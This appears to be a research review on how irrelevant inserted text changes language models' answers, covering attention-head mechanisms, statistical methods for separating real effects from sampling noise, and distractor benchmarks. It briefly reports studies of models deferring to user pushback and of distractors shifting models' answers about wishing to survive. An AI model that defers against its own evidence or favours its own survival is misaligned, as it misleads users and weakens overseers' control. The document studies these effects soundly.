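| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

These results are for a single question. Averaged over many facts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

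A fall in a token's logit lowers its probability only if the logits of competing tokens fall less, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.45 after a short irrelevant sentence, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. In the figures from Niu and colleagues, the correct answer's logit fell by 1.23 after an irrelevant statement. That would have cut its probability from 38 to about 15 percent if no other logit had changed, but its average probability was still 35 percent. Llama's correct answer lost more of its lead after a longer irrelevant passage of about 100 tokens, which lowered its logit by 1.88 and its lead by 1.20.

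Kukreja and colleagues followed the effect of "Computers are useful" through the model in stages, beginning with the feed-forward networks, which add associated information to each word. These networks add support for words connected with Germany at "Germany" and for words connected with computers at "Computers". The irrelevant sentence left the support added at "Germany" almost unchanged, so the loss of support for "Berlin" doesn't mean that the model's information about Germany has disappeared.

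Next, some attention heads copy the word "Computers" to the last position. To check that these heads transmit the word's identity, the researchers swapped the source word for another while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. They also tested whether copying needs a repeated word as a cue, as induction does by definition. When they removed the cue, the copying heads kept 7 to 26 percent of their support for the copied word, while heads chosen for induction kept at most 4 percent. The same head can therefore contribute to both induction and entrainment, and the cue makes copying much stronger in these heads.

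Attention heads in the middle layers then select possible answers. The word "capital" indicates that the answer should be a city. When the added text contains the correct answer, these heads give it 19 to 27 percent of their attention, compared with about 1 percent for unrelated text. At this stage, the model has kept its information about Germany and mostly ignored the text about computers, but it still becomes less likely to answer "Berlin".

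To find where this happens, Kukreja and colleagues calculated how much each head's output directly supports the correct answer, first without the irrelevant text and then with it. They scored each head as follows and averaged the result over many prompts:

intrusion score = (attention to irrelevant text) × (loss of direct support for the correct answer)

If a head's support increased, the researchers counted the loss as zero. They call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads. They split each intrusion head's output into two parts, one from the irrelevant text and one from everything else, mainly the question.

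The contributions from the irrelevant text raised the score of the distracting words but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer, which lost support because the contributions from the question weakened. This was clearest in GPT-2 XL, where the intrusion heads' direct support for the correct answer fell by 2.95, of which only 0.04 came from the irrelevant text. In Llama, the whole fall was just 0.06. These numbers are not on the same scale as the final logits, so we can't use them to work out how much of the total loss the heads account for.

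Limited attention may partly explain the weaker contributions in GPT-2 XL and Qwen, where the irrelevant sentence took some attention away from the question. A head that attends to computers has less attention left for Germany. In Llama and Mistral, however, the irrelevant sentence drew nearly all its attention from the marker at the start of the text. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss of support came from the last position, whose vector earlier layers had already changed. The heads that copy "Computers" there don't seem to cause the change in how intrusion heads distribute their attention, since the correct answer's probability hardly moved when the researchers removed the copying heads' influence on that step. The study narrows down where support is lost but doesn't fully explain why.

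### How much lost accuracy can be recovered?

Kukreja and colleagues then tried to repair the damage on four tasks, two with arithmetic problems and two with questions about passages of text. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA asks about medical abstracts. In both, the model still received the useful text along with irrelevant passages. They calculated recovery as a share of the accuracy lost:

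recovery = 100 × (accuracy after repair − accuracy with distractors) ÷ (accuracy without distractors − accuracy with distractors)

| Task | Clean state restored | About ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM-DC) | 96.7% | 57.3% |
| Arithmetic (GSM-IC) | 108.8% | 58.5% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 48.5% |
| PubMedQA | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% |

In the first method, residual patching, the researchers ran the model a second time without the distractors, took the vector at the last position and put it into the run with distractors. This recovered 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy on average. It is not a practical defence, because anyone who can remove the distractors can use the answer from the second run. The high figure is also less surprising given that, in Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the vector at layer 30 of 32, when the model had almost finished computing its answer.

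The second method, head masking, needs no clean run. The researchers used simple factual questions to choose about ten intrusion heads in each model, leaving out those the model relies on most to find answers in the context. They used the same heads for all four tasks. Then they blocked these heads from carrying information from the added context to the last position. A blocked head's remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. For example, if a head gave 20 percent of its attention to the context, its other weights grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Masking therefore removes the distractor's contribution and strengthens what the head takes from the question. Masking the 20 heads with the highest scores, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only 30.5 percent.

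Results vary widely around the 57 percent average for masking ten heads. On HotpotQA with four irrelevant passages, masking did not change Llama's accuracy of 44 percent, but with six passages it raised accuracy from 22 to 56 percent. The appendix gives a recovery of 45.3 percent for PubMedQA instead of 63.3, which would lower the overall average to 52. On simple factual questions, masking 20 heads in the same way did not reliably raise the probability of the correct answer in Llama or Qwen, even though masking helped both on the longer tasks.

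Masking also requires someone to specify which part of the model's input is context, and masking can't distinguish the useful parts of that context from the rest. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one that stated the answer, masking both sentences made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

### Do the explanations fit together?

Niu and colleagues, Zheng and Shi, and Kukreja and colleagues agree that a model can give irrelevant words a higher score after they appear in the prompt, and that a minority of attention heads is responsible. The last two groups also changed other heads for comparison, which usually had a much smaller effect. The groups differ mostly in emphasis on whether the heads are shared across relations or specific to one. The first two both found that heads identified for one relation also work for others, but work best for their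 own.

The relation between entrainment heads and intrusion heads is less clear. Kukreja and colleagues found that none of Llama's 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads were among the 36 entrainment heads for country capitals. But two unrelated sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, and would share none about half the time. The result shows that the two sets aren't largely the same, but it doesn't show that entrainment and intrusion use separate mechanisms. Better evidence of a difference is that 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads. Nobody has yet compared the intrusion heads with the shared set that Zheng and Shi found, which would be a fairer test.

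Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Training a mask means searching for any combination of heads that widens the gap between two answers, so different runs can find different combinations. The intrusion score ranks each head separately by how much it reduces support for the correct answer. This ranking was stable across tasks, with at least nine of the top ten heads for factual questions also in the top ten for each of five other tasks.

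It is also uncertain how far the results apply to instruction-tuned models. Ren and Wang found that disabling heads hardly changed priming in the tuned models they tested. But when Liu and Chu disabled the shared heads they had found, entrainment fell about as much in tuned models as in base models. The two studies selected heads in different ways and measured different effects, so both results could be right.

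All the findings about particular heads come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and token-level entrainment has been measured only in models with up to 13 billion. Researchers have studied larger models only with methods that do not identify heads. Liu and Chu measured sentence repetition in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Kukreja and colleagues restored the clean state in models of the same size. Finding or disabling heads requires access to a model's internal computations, which developers of the leading commercial models do not give to the public.

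## How can a real effect of inserted text be told from chance?

A chatbot can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) measured this in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, using three OpenAI models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They tested how often a model changes its answer when the options appear in a different order, and as a check they also repeated one order exactly. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer to 21.0 percent of the questions when the order changed, and to 16.8 percent when nothing changed. The figures were 6.7 and 6.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 1.6 and 1.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Without the repeat, one could easily have attributed every change to the order of the options.

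Tests of inserted text have the same problem. Researchers who read a model's probabilities directly, as in the experiments on BERT, mostly avoid it, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities each time. But a chatbot draws its answer at random from those probabilities, and for the leading models the answer is often all researchers can see. They then need to take care at every step, from choosing the questions to the final checks.

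### Choosing the questions

Kassner and Schütze kept only questions that BERT had answered correctly, which hid any gains from the inserted text. The filter did not create false losses, because BERT's first choice for a blank stays the same from run to run. When answers are drawn at random, the same filter hides gains and also creates false losses, because a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time even if no text is inserted.

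Suppose a model always gets 60 out of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. On a first run it gets about 70 right, including ten by luck. A researcher keeps those 70 and asks them again after a prefix that has no effect. The model now gets about 65 right, because it misses about five of the ten it got by luck. Accuracy seems to have fallen from 100 to 93 percent. The model would also have correctly answered about five of the questions it missed the first time, but the researcher didn't ask them again.

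If *p* is the model's true chance of answering a question correctly, the expected false loss is

false loss = average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of p

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or 7 percent. If the questions ranged evenly from impossible to certain, it would be a third.

When people select cases for an extreme score, luck has usually contributed to that score, and the next score tends to be less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Psychologists have met the same problem in research on unconscious processes, where they select participants who seem unaware of a stimulus and test whether it influenced them anyway. *Regressive research* points out that if the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would still appear to show an unconscious influence, because many of its members would have been aware of the stimulus.

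The false loss grows when a question must stay correct over several rounds. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) defines retention as the share of initially correct questions that stay correct in every later presentation, up to the eighth. A question that a model gets right 90 percent of the time has only a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of staying correct in seven more presentations, even if all of them are identical. A retention score therefore means little unless it is reported with the score for identical repeats.

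The simplest remedy is to keep every question. If the test has to use facts the model knows, researchers can use one set of the model's answers to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline. In the example above, the fresh baseline would be 93 percent, and a harmless prefix would not change it.

### Writing the text and choosing controls

A test should use several versions of the inserted text, because a single passage can't show whether an effect comes from the kind of text or from its particular words. Small differences in form also matter. Misra and colleagues used single words or a fixed frame because natural sentences written for two different primes would also have differed in their other words.

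Each control then answers a different question.

| The test prefix compared with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No prefix | The total effect of adding the text |
| An unrelated prefix of the same form | The effect of relatedness in meaning |
| A neutral prefix of equal length | The effect of the content, with length held constant |
| The same prefix further away, or elsewhere in the prompt | The effect of distance or position |

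The neutral prefix also splits the total effect into two parts:

total effect = (test prefix − neutral prefix) + (neutral prefix − no prefix)

The first part is due to the content of the inserted text, and the second to the presence of any text of that length. A distance test also needs a run with only the filler, which Kassner and Schütze did not report for their 20 neutral sentences.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much such controls can change a result. They studied whether models give in when a user disagrees with an answer. Each test replayed a question, an answer and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. The control deleted only the user's line. Models sometimes changed their answer in the control too, and in one part of the study Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 26 percent of the time. Anyone who only counted changed answers would have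 attributed such changes to the user's line.

Another part of the study replaced the model's answer with a planted verdict, either alone or with a written argument, to test whether the argument would help the model hold that position. It helped a little, but filler of the same length that claimed careful thought and contained no argument had much of the same effect.

Their study contains another case of regression to the mean. When they planted an answer that a model rarely gives, nine of ten models moved back to their usual answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often under pushback than in the control, almost regardless of what the user said. Most of that movement was a return to the models' normal behaviour, so it is poor evidence that they were deferring to the user.

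### Drawing enough answers

How large a change can luck produce? Take a question that a model answers correctly half the time, and ask it 20 times with a prefix and 20 times without. Assume that the prefix has no effect. The two scores will rarely be equal. If *n* is the number of answers in each condition, the average size of the gap is approximately

average gap ≈ √(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.798 × 0.158, or 12.6 percentage points. The exact binomial value is 12.5. For a question that the model gets right 90 percent of the time, the gap is still 7.3 points. It is zero only when the model is always right or always wrong.

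Adding more questions does not shrink the average size of the change per question. Across 500 such questions, it would still be 12.5 points, although the gains and losses would cancel and the average accuracy would typically move by less than one point. Only more answers per question reduce the average size of the change, and halving it takes four times as many.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token every time. If the probability of a correct answer fell from 51 to 49 percent, the model would go from always right to always wrong on that question, while a fall from 95 to 55 percent would not change its answer. Miller recommends drawing several answers per question or, where a model gives its answer in the first token, using that token's probability.

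The limits of single answers also appear in Cacioli (2026), *Beyond the Mean*, which compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a small update, on 2,000 questions. Cacioli borrowed a measure that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed:

reliable change index = (new accuracy − old accuracy) ÷ standard error of the difference

A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli drew ten answers per question from each model and compared the results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and 25 percent of the changes they showed were not reliable. These percentages are rough because Cacioli used the same standard error for every question, and a gap of 20 points was enough to count as reliable, even though a question with even odds would show a gap that large by chance about half the time.

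Comparing two conditions on the same questions makes a test much more sensitive, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two models tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the models' scores are treated as unrelated, they must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A test of inserted text can use the same method by asking each question with and without the text.

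### Choosing a score

Average accuracy can hide large changes. In this made-up example, a prefix leaves the average exactly where it was.

| Question | Right without prefix | Right with prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | −60 |
| B | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| E | 0% | 60% | +60 |
| Average | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The average size of the change is 32 points. If the researcher had kept only questions A and B, which the model usually gets right, the prefix would seem to lower accuracy by 40 points.

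In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) enlarged the collection of web pages that a question-answering system could search. On 400 questions, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time. Ning and Li had also asked every question twice under each condition, and those repeated answers differed in meaning 10.9 percent of the time. Subtracting this rate leaves about 10 points that they can attribute to the larger collection. The correction matters even more for exact wording, which differed in 81.2 percent of answers after the change but also in 74.8 percent when the collection stayed the same.

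When researchers can see inside the model, they have other scores to choose from.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is right | Shifts too small to change an answer, and changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Log-probability margin | The model's preference for the right answer over one wrong answer | A third answer that overtakes both |
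| Logit | The raw score of one token | Whether competing tokens moved as well |
| Rank | The token's place among all candidates | How far ahead or behind it is |

The margin equals the difference between the two logits, because the total used to turn logits into probabilities cancels out:

log P(right) − log P(wrong) = logit(right) − logit(wrong)

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and two wrong answers have logits of 8 and 6. If the 6 rises to 12, that answer becomes the model's first choice, but the margin between the right answer and the other wrong answer is still 2.

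A chatbot may also write a different answer from the one its next-token probabilities favor, which weakens every score based on them. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers in several chatbots. In Gemma and Llama 2, the letter assigned to an option affected the written answers less than the first-token probabilities, even after a correction for that bias. It is therefore safest to report both a probability score and the accuracy of the written answers.

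### Checking the test itself

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked the reliability of a test for changes in a model's behaviour after further training. One check was a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. For another, Kaplan created changes of known strength by training models on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. When the test found nothing, Kaplan also calculated how large a change it could have missed.

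These checks are easy to apply to inserted text. For the null test, researchers can run the condition without a prefix twice. To produce a change in a known direction, they can insert a sentence that states the right answer or a plausible wrong one. If even that has no visible effect, the test is probably too weak to detect the effects of subtler text.

Error bars also have to reflect the number of independent questions. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and counted them as one question, because a model tends to answer them similarly. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make error bars three times too small. In a test of inserted text, 20 answers to the same question improve the estimate for that question, but they still count as one question.

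### Nonsense before the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) applied many of these precautions to eight models. They wrote ten 10,000-token passages of pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm qzdk cfkywa", and put one in a separate message before each question. They chose nonsense because it is very unlikely to contain a hint or a competing answer.

The questions came from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and GPQA covers the sciences at graduate level. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers. The researchers took 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Every model answered each question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice for each of the ten passages. The models used no step-by-step reasoning, or as little as their settings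 allowed.

For question *i*, let sᵢ₀ be the share of right answers without a passage and sᵢⱼ the share after passage *j*. With *M* passages, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

Instability (INS) is the average size of this change over all *N* questions, whichever way it goes:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the most harmed questions, here the worst tenth. If *T* is that group and *m* the number of questions in it, then

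WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the questions in T

In the made-up example with five questions, INS is 32 points, and the WTD for the worst fifth is 60. Both measures first average over the ten passages, so a question that one passage helps and another harms can look stable. INS may therefore understate how much a single passage matters.

### Estimating the noise floor

Chance inflates both measures, because INS counts every random difference as positive and WTD selects the questions with the worst luck. If all 500 questions had even odds and the passages had no effect, INS would still be 12.5 points and WTD about 27.5.

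Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that draws repeatedly from existing data. For each question, they drew at random, with repeats allowed, from the 20 answers given without a passage. One group of draws stood in for the baseline and ten others for the passages. All the groups came from the same answers, so any difference between them was due to chance. They calculated INS and WTD for this simulated experiment, repeated it 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the observed values.

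The table shows the results for GPQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Observed INS | Noise floor | Adjusted INS | Adjusted WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
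| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Noise accounted for almost half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability and most of gpt-oss-120b's. Mistral Large 3 had little noise, and the nonsense text had a large effect on it. On the worst tenth of the questions, it lost more than half of its answers when the nonsense was inserted.

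Subtracting the floor probably removes too much. Zhang and colleagues also estimated WTD by using half of the answers to find the most harmed questions and the other half to measure the harm, so luck in the selection could not inflate the result. This gave a higher value than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA, the WTD of GPT-5.5 was 15.6 instead of 12.2, and that of Mistral Large 3 was 61.7 instead of 53.2. A likely reason is that when a passage does great harm, luck makes the measured loss too small about as often as too large. Luck then adds little to the average, but subtraction still removes the full floor.

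### Which answers changed

GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, although its adjusted INS reached 4.9 and its WTD reached 12.2. So there were real changes in both directions, which largely cancelled out in the average. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that were harmed most together accounted for 88 percent of the total change.

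Some changes were less balanced. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, where its INS was 6.9. In both cases, much of the effect is visible in the average accuracy. A low INS can also result from low initial accuracy. GPT-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it initially answered just 3.8 percent of those questions correctly.

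For example, when asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first answered 19 both with and without the nonsense. Without it, the model then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20, but after the nonsense it got the sum wrong and kept 19. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, the model correctly chose E after the nonsense, but without it chose Z, which is not a vowel.

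Different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noise pulls such correlations towards zero, so Zhang and colleagues checked how consistent each model's changes were by splitting its answers into halves. The changes in one half correlated with those in the other at between 0.60 and 0.87, which is high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. Noise therefore doesn't explain the lack of correlation on MMLU-Pro, and researchers can't expect a list of one model's fragile questions to work for another. Consistency within a model was much lower in some other cases, such as gpt-oss-120b on GPQA (0.22), so a lack of correlation between models is weaker evidence there.

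A model's own uncertainty is a better guide to which answers will change. In GPT-5.4, questions with less consistent answers at baseline tended to change more, though not in any particular direction. Noise can inflate this relationship. The correlation was 0.66 on a log-odds scale when the same answers were used to measure both uncertainty and change, but 0.21 when separate answers were used for each. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern when users disagreed with a model. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model had been close to evenly split than on those where its answers had all agreed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three other models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous did not predict anything.

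### Length, reasoning and training

Just ten tokens of nonsense caused some instability. In GPT-5.4, WTD kept rising as the text grew to 10,000 tokens, while in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100 tokens. Long and short texts also affected different questions. The changes after 10 tokens and after 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08 in GPT-5.4 and 0.24 in GPT-5.5.

The effect also occurs with text other than nonsense. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, web pages, and earlier exchanges about other questions from the same benchmark. The earlier exchanges produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, perhaps because they look most like the task. Changes under different kinds of text correlated at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

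Those correlations are weak evidence that the same questions are fragile under every kind of text. If each change was measured from the same 20 baseline answers, as seems likely, then sampling noise in the baseline shifted all the changes for a question in the same direction. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between two texts that had no effect. Better evidence comes from Olmo 3, a small open model whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, without sampling noise. Its average correlation between kinds of text was 0.70.

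Reasoning before answering made models more stable. In GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, its INS fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, its WTD fell only from 11.8 to 7.6. More thinking can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it is less likely to recover a fact the model failed to recall.

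Training made models less stable. Zhang and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through its development and found that instability appeared during the initial training, as the model's accuracy improved. Instability rose markedly when the developers trained the model on examples of good answers to instructions, although accuracy changed only modestly at that stage. Finished chat models were also less stable than their base versions. WTD was 21.3 in Qwen3.5-9B against 13.7 in its base version, and 40.7 in Gemma 4 12B against 24.5.

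The score for these smaller models was the probability of the correct option, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If further training makes a model more confident, its probabilities lie closer to 0 or 1, so switching between a right and a wrong answer changes the score more. Gemma's average accuracy also rose from 58.5 to 78.5 percent, so there were more right answers that inserted text could turn into wrong ones. Comparing the two versions on a log-odds scale, or on questions where they start from similar probabilities, would help to separate these explanations from a real loss of stability.

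## How much does irrelevant text harm current models, and can training prevent it?

Thousands of tokens of nonsense hardly affected GPT-5.5's average accuracy, although they changed many individual answers. Text that resembles the question does more harm. In a recent test with logic problems, such text lowered the scores of the two best models by less than two points and those of others by 3 to 26. Training can reduce the loss, but most of the gains so far are modest and come from small models.

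### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

The best-known early test is GSM-IC, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. They added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which does not change the answer, 24.

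The researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems, varying its topic, the size of its number, and whether it mentioned someone connected with the people in the problem. This produced 58,052 versions. They tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, with several ways of prompting them to work step by step. Without the extra sentence, Codex solved 95 percent of the problems with the standard step-by-step prompt. But neither model solved every version of more than 18 percent of the problems it could solve in their original form.

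That figure makes the harm look worse than it is, because a single failure among a problem's many versions counts against the whole problem. Even with only 40 versions, a model with an independent 96 percent chance of solving each one would solve all 40 about 20 percent of the time (0.96⁴⁰). The irrelevant sentence made right answers less frequent, but the models could still produce them. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem, at least one was right in up to 99.7 percent of cases.

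The size of the irrelevant number made little difference. Overlap in wording between the irrelevant text and the original problem mattered more. This fits the misprime results, where a wrong answer of the right type did more harm than a random word.

Shi and colleagues also tried two simple remedies, and both helped consistently. One was to tell the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". The other was to show it a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence, such as one about Liz's peaches in a problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples.

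In 2024, researchers at Apple made the extra text harder to dismiss. Their test, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent.

### Up to fifteen distractors

Both tests add a single remark, so they can't show how the harm grows with the amount of irrelevant text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a test called GSM-DC to measure this. A program generates a network of quantities, picks the ones needed for the answer, and turns a chosen number of the others into distractors. It then writes the network as a word problem. For example, a problem may ask for the number of meat markets on one campus and also state how many supermarkets another campus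 has.

On problems with five reasoning steps, xAI's Grok-3 Beta scored 43 percent with one distractor and 19 percent with fifteen. GPT-4.1's score fell from 26 to 2 percent. The decline was steeper on longer problems.

A solution counts toward these scores only if every intermediate equation is correct and each step uses only quantities that the model has already defined. Accuracy on final answers alone also fell, but stayed relatively high. The problems also use unusual arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 4, so 4 × 4 equals 1. GPT-4.1 scored 26 percent with a single distractor, which suggests that the strict format caused many of the failures even before more distractors were added.

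Yang and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which the error rate grows with the number of distractors *m* as

error rate ∝ mᵟ

For Grok-3 Beta, the reported exponent δ is 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. An exponent of 0.49 would make the error rate 3.8 times as high with fifteen distractors as with one (15^0.49), but the rate on the five-step problems rose only 1.4-fold, from 57 to 81 percent. Harm may still grow with the length of the problem, but this exponent exaggerates the growth.

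### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests beyond arithmetic. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, covers eleven existing datasets in four areas: answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as whether a model relies on social stereotypes), and using software tools to serve customers. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in one version without a distractor and three versions that add random documents, unrelated chats, or hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the question but do not help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hard negatives for the datasets that lacked them, and a model checked that these texts neither changed nor revealed the answer.

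They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard negatives, a drop of 38 percent. In the weakest of the seven models, the drop was 81 percent, and the paper's summary highlights a fall of "up to 80%". These averages are harmonic means:

harmonic mean = n ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A very low score has a large reciprocal, so one bad result can pull the harmonic mean down sharply. The weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama, scored 10.2 on a retail task without distractors and 0.8 with hard negatives. Without that task, the model's harmonic mean falls by 51 percent instead of 81. The table gives ordinary averages for five of the models, calculated from the published scores.

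| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives | Fall with hard negatives | Same fall, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 29% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 26% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 21% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small Llama version) | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 45% | 81% |

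A loss of 20 to 30 percent in four capable models is still large, but it is very uneven. Five of the eleven datasets account for 86 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss with hard negatives. On MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. This makes sense if the main difficulty is deciding which text to trust. A model can ignore the text around a competition problem because the problem contains everything it needs, but it can't answer a question about documents without relying on some of them.

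The scores also don't directly measure how often a single answer is right. For most datasets, Lee and colleagues drew several answers, eight unless the original benchmark set a number, and estimated the chance that at least one was correct. A model that is right half the time on a question has a 99.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. For the customer-service tasks, they instead required every attempt to succeed.

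Random text can change models' answers to questions about alignment, but it affects scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, much less than the paper implies. One of the paper's main claims is that random text is enough to make models misaligned, and both of its examples are from BBQ, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. But the results table lists those scores under hard negatives, not random text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 with random documents and 84 with unrelated chats, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 and 85. Results from multiple-choice questions about a model's wish to survive support the claim better, since unrelated chats cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on them from 84.4 to 53.7.

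They also gave models tools, including search and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. This raised scores on clean questions but lowered them on questions with distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied on whatever the tools returned, and that mistakes in one step carried over into the next.

### Newer models on logic problems

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 date from 2025. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and shows much smaller losses among the best of them. Each problem consists of rules about one subject, such as "if a food item is perishable and served hot, it is not sour", and a conclusion that the model has to label true, false or unknown. A program adds up to 20 distractor rules, none of which changes the right answer. Some copy a real rule but replace one property with a new one, and others connect a property in the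 problem to invented ones.

The table shows accuracy on 576 problems at each level.

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.8% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% | 13.4 |
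| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 66.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.3% | 26.4 |

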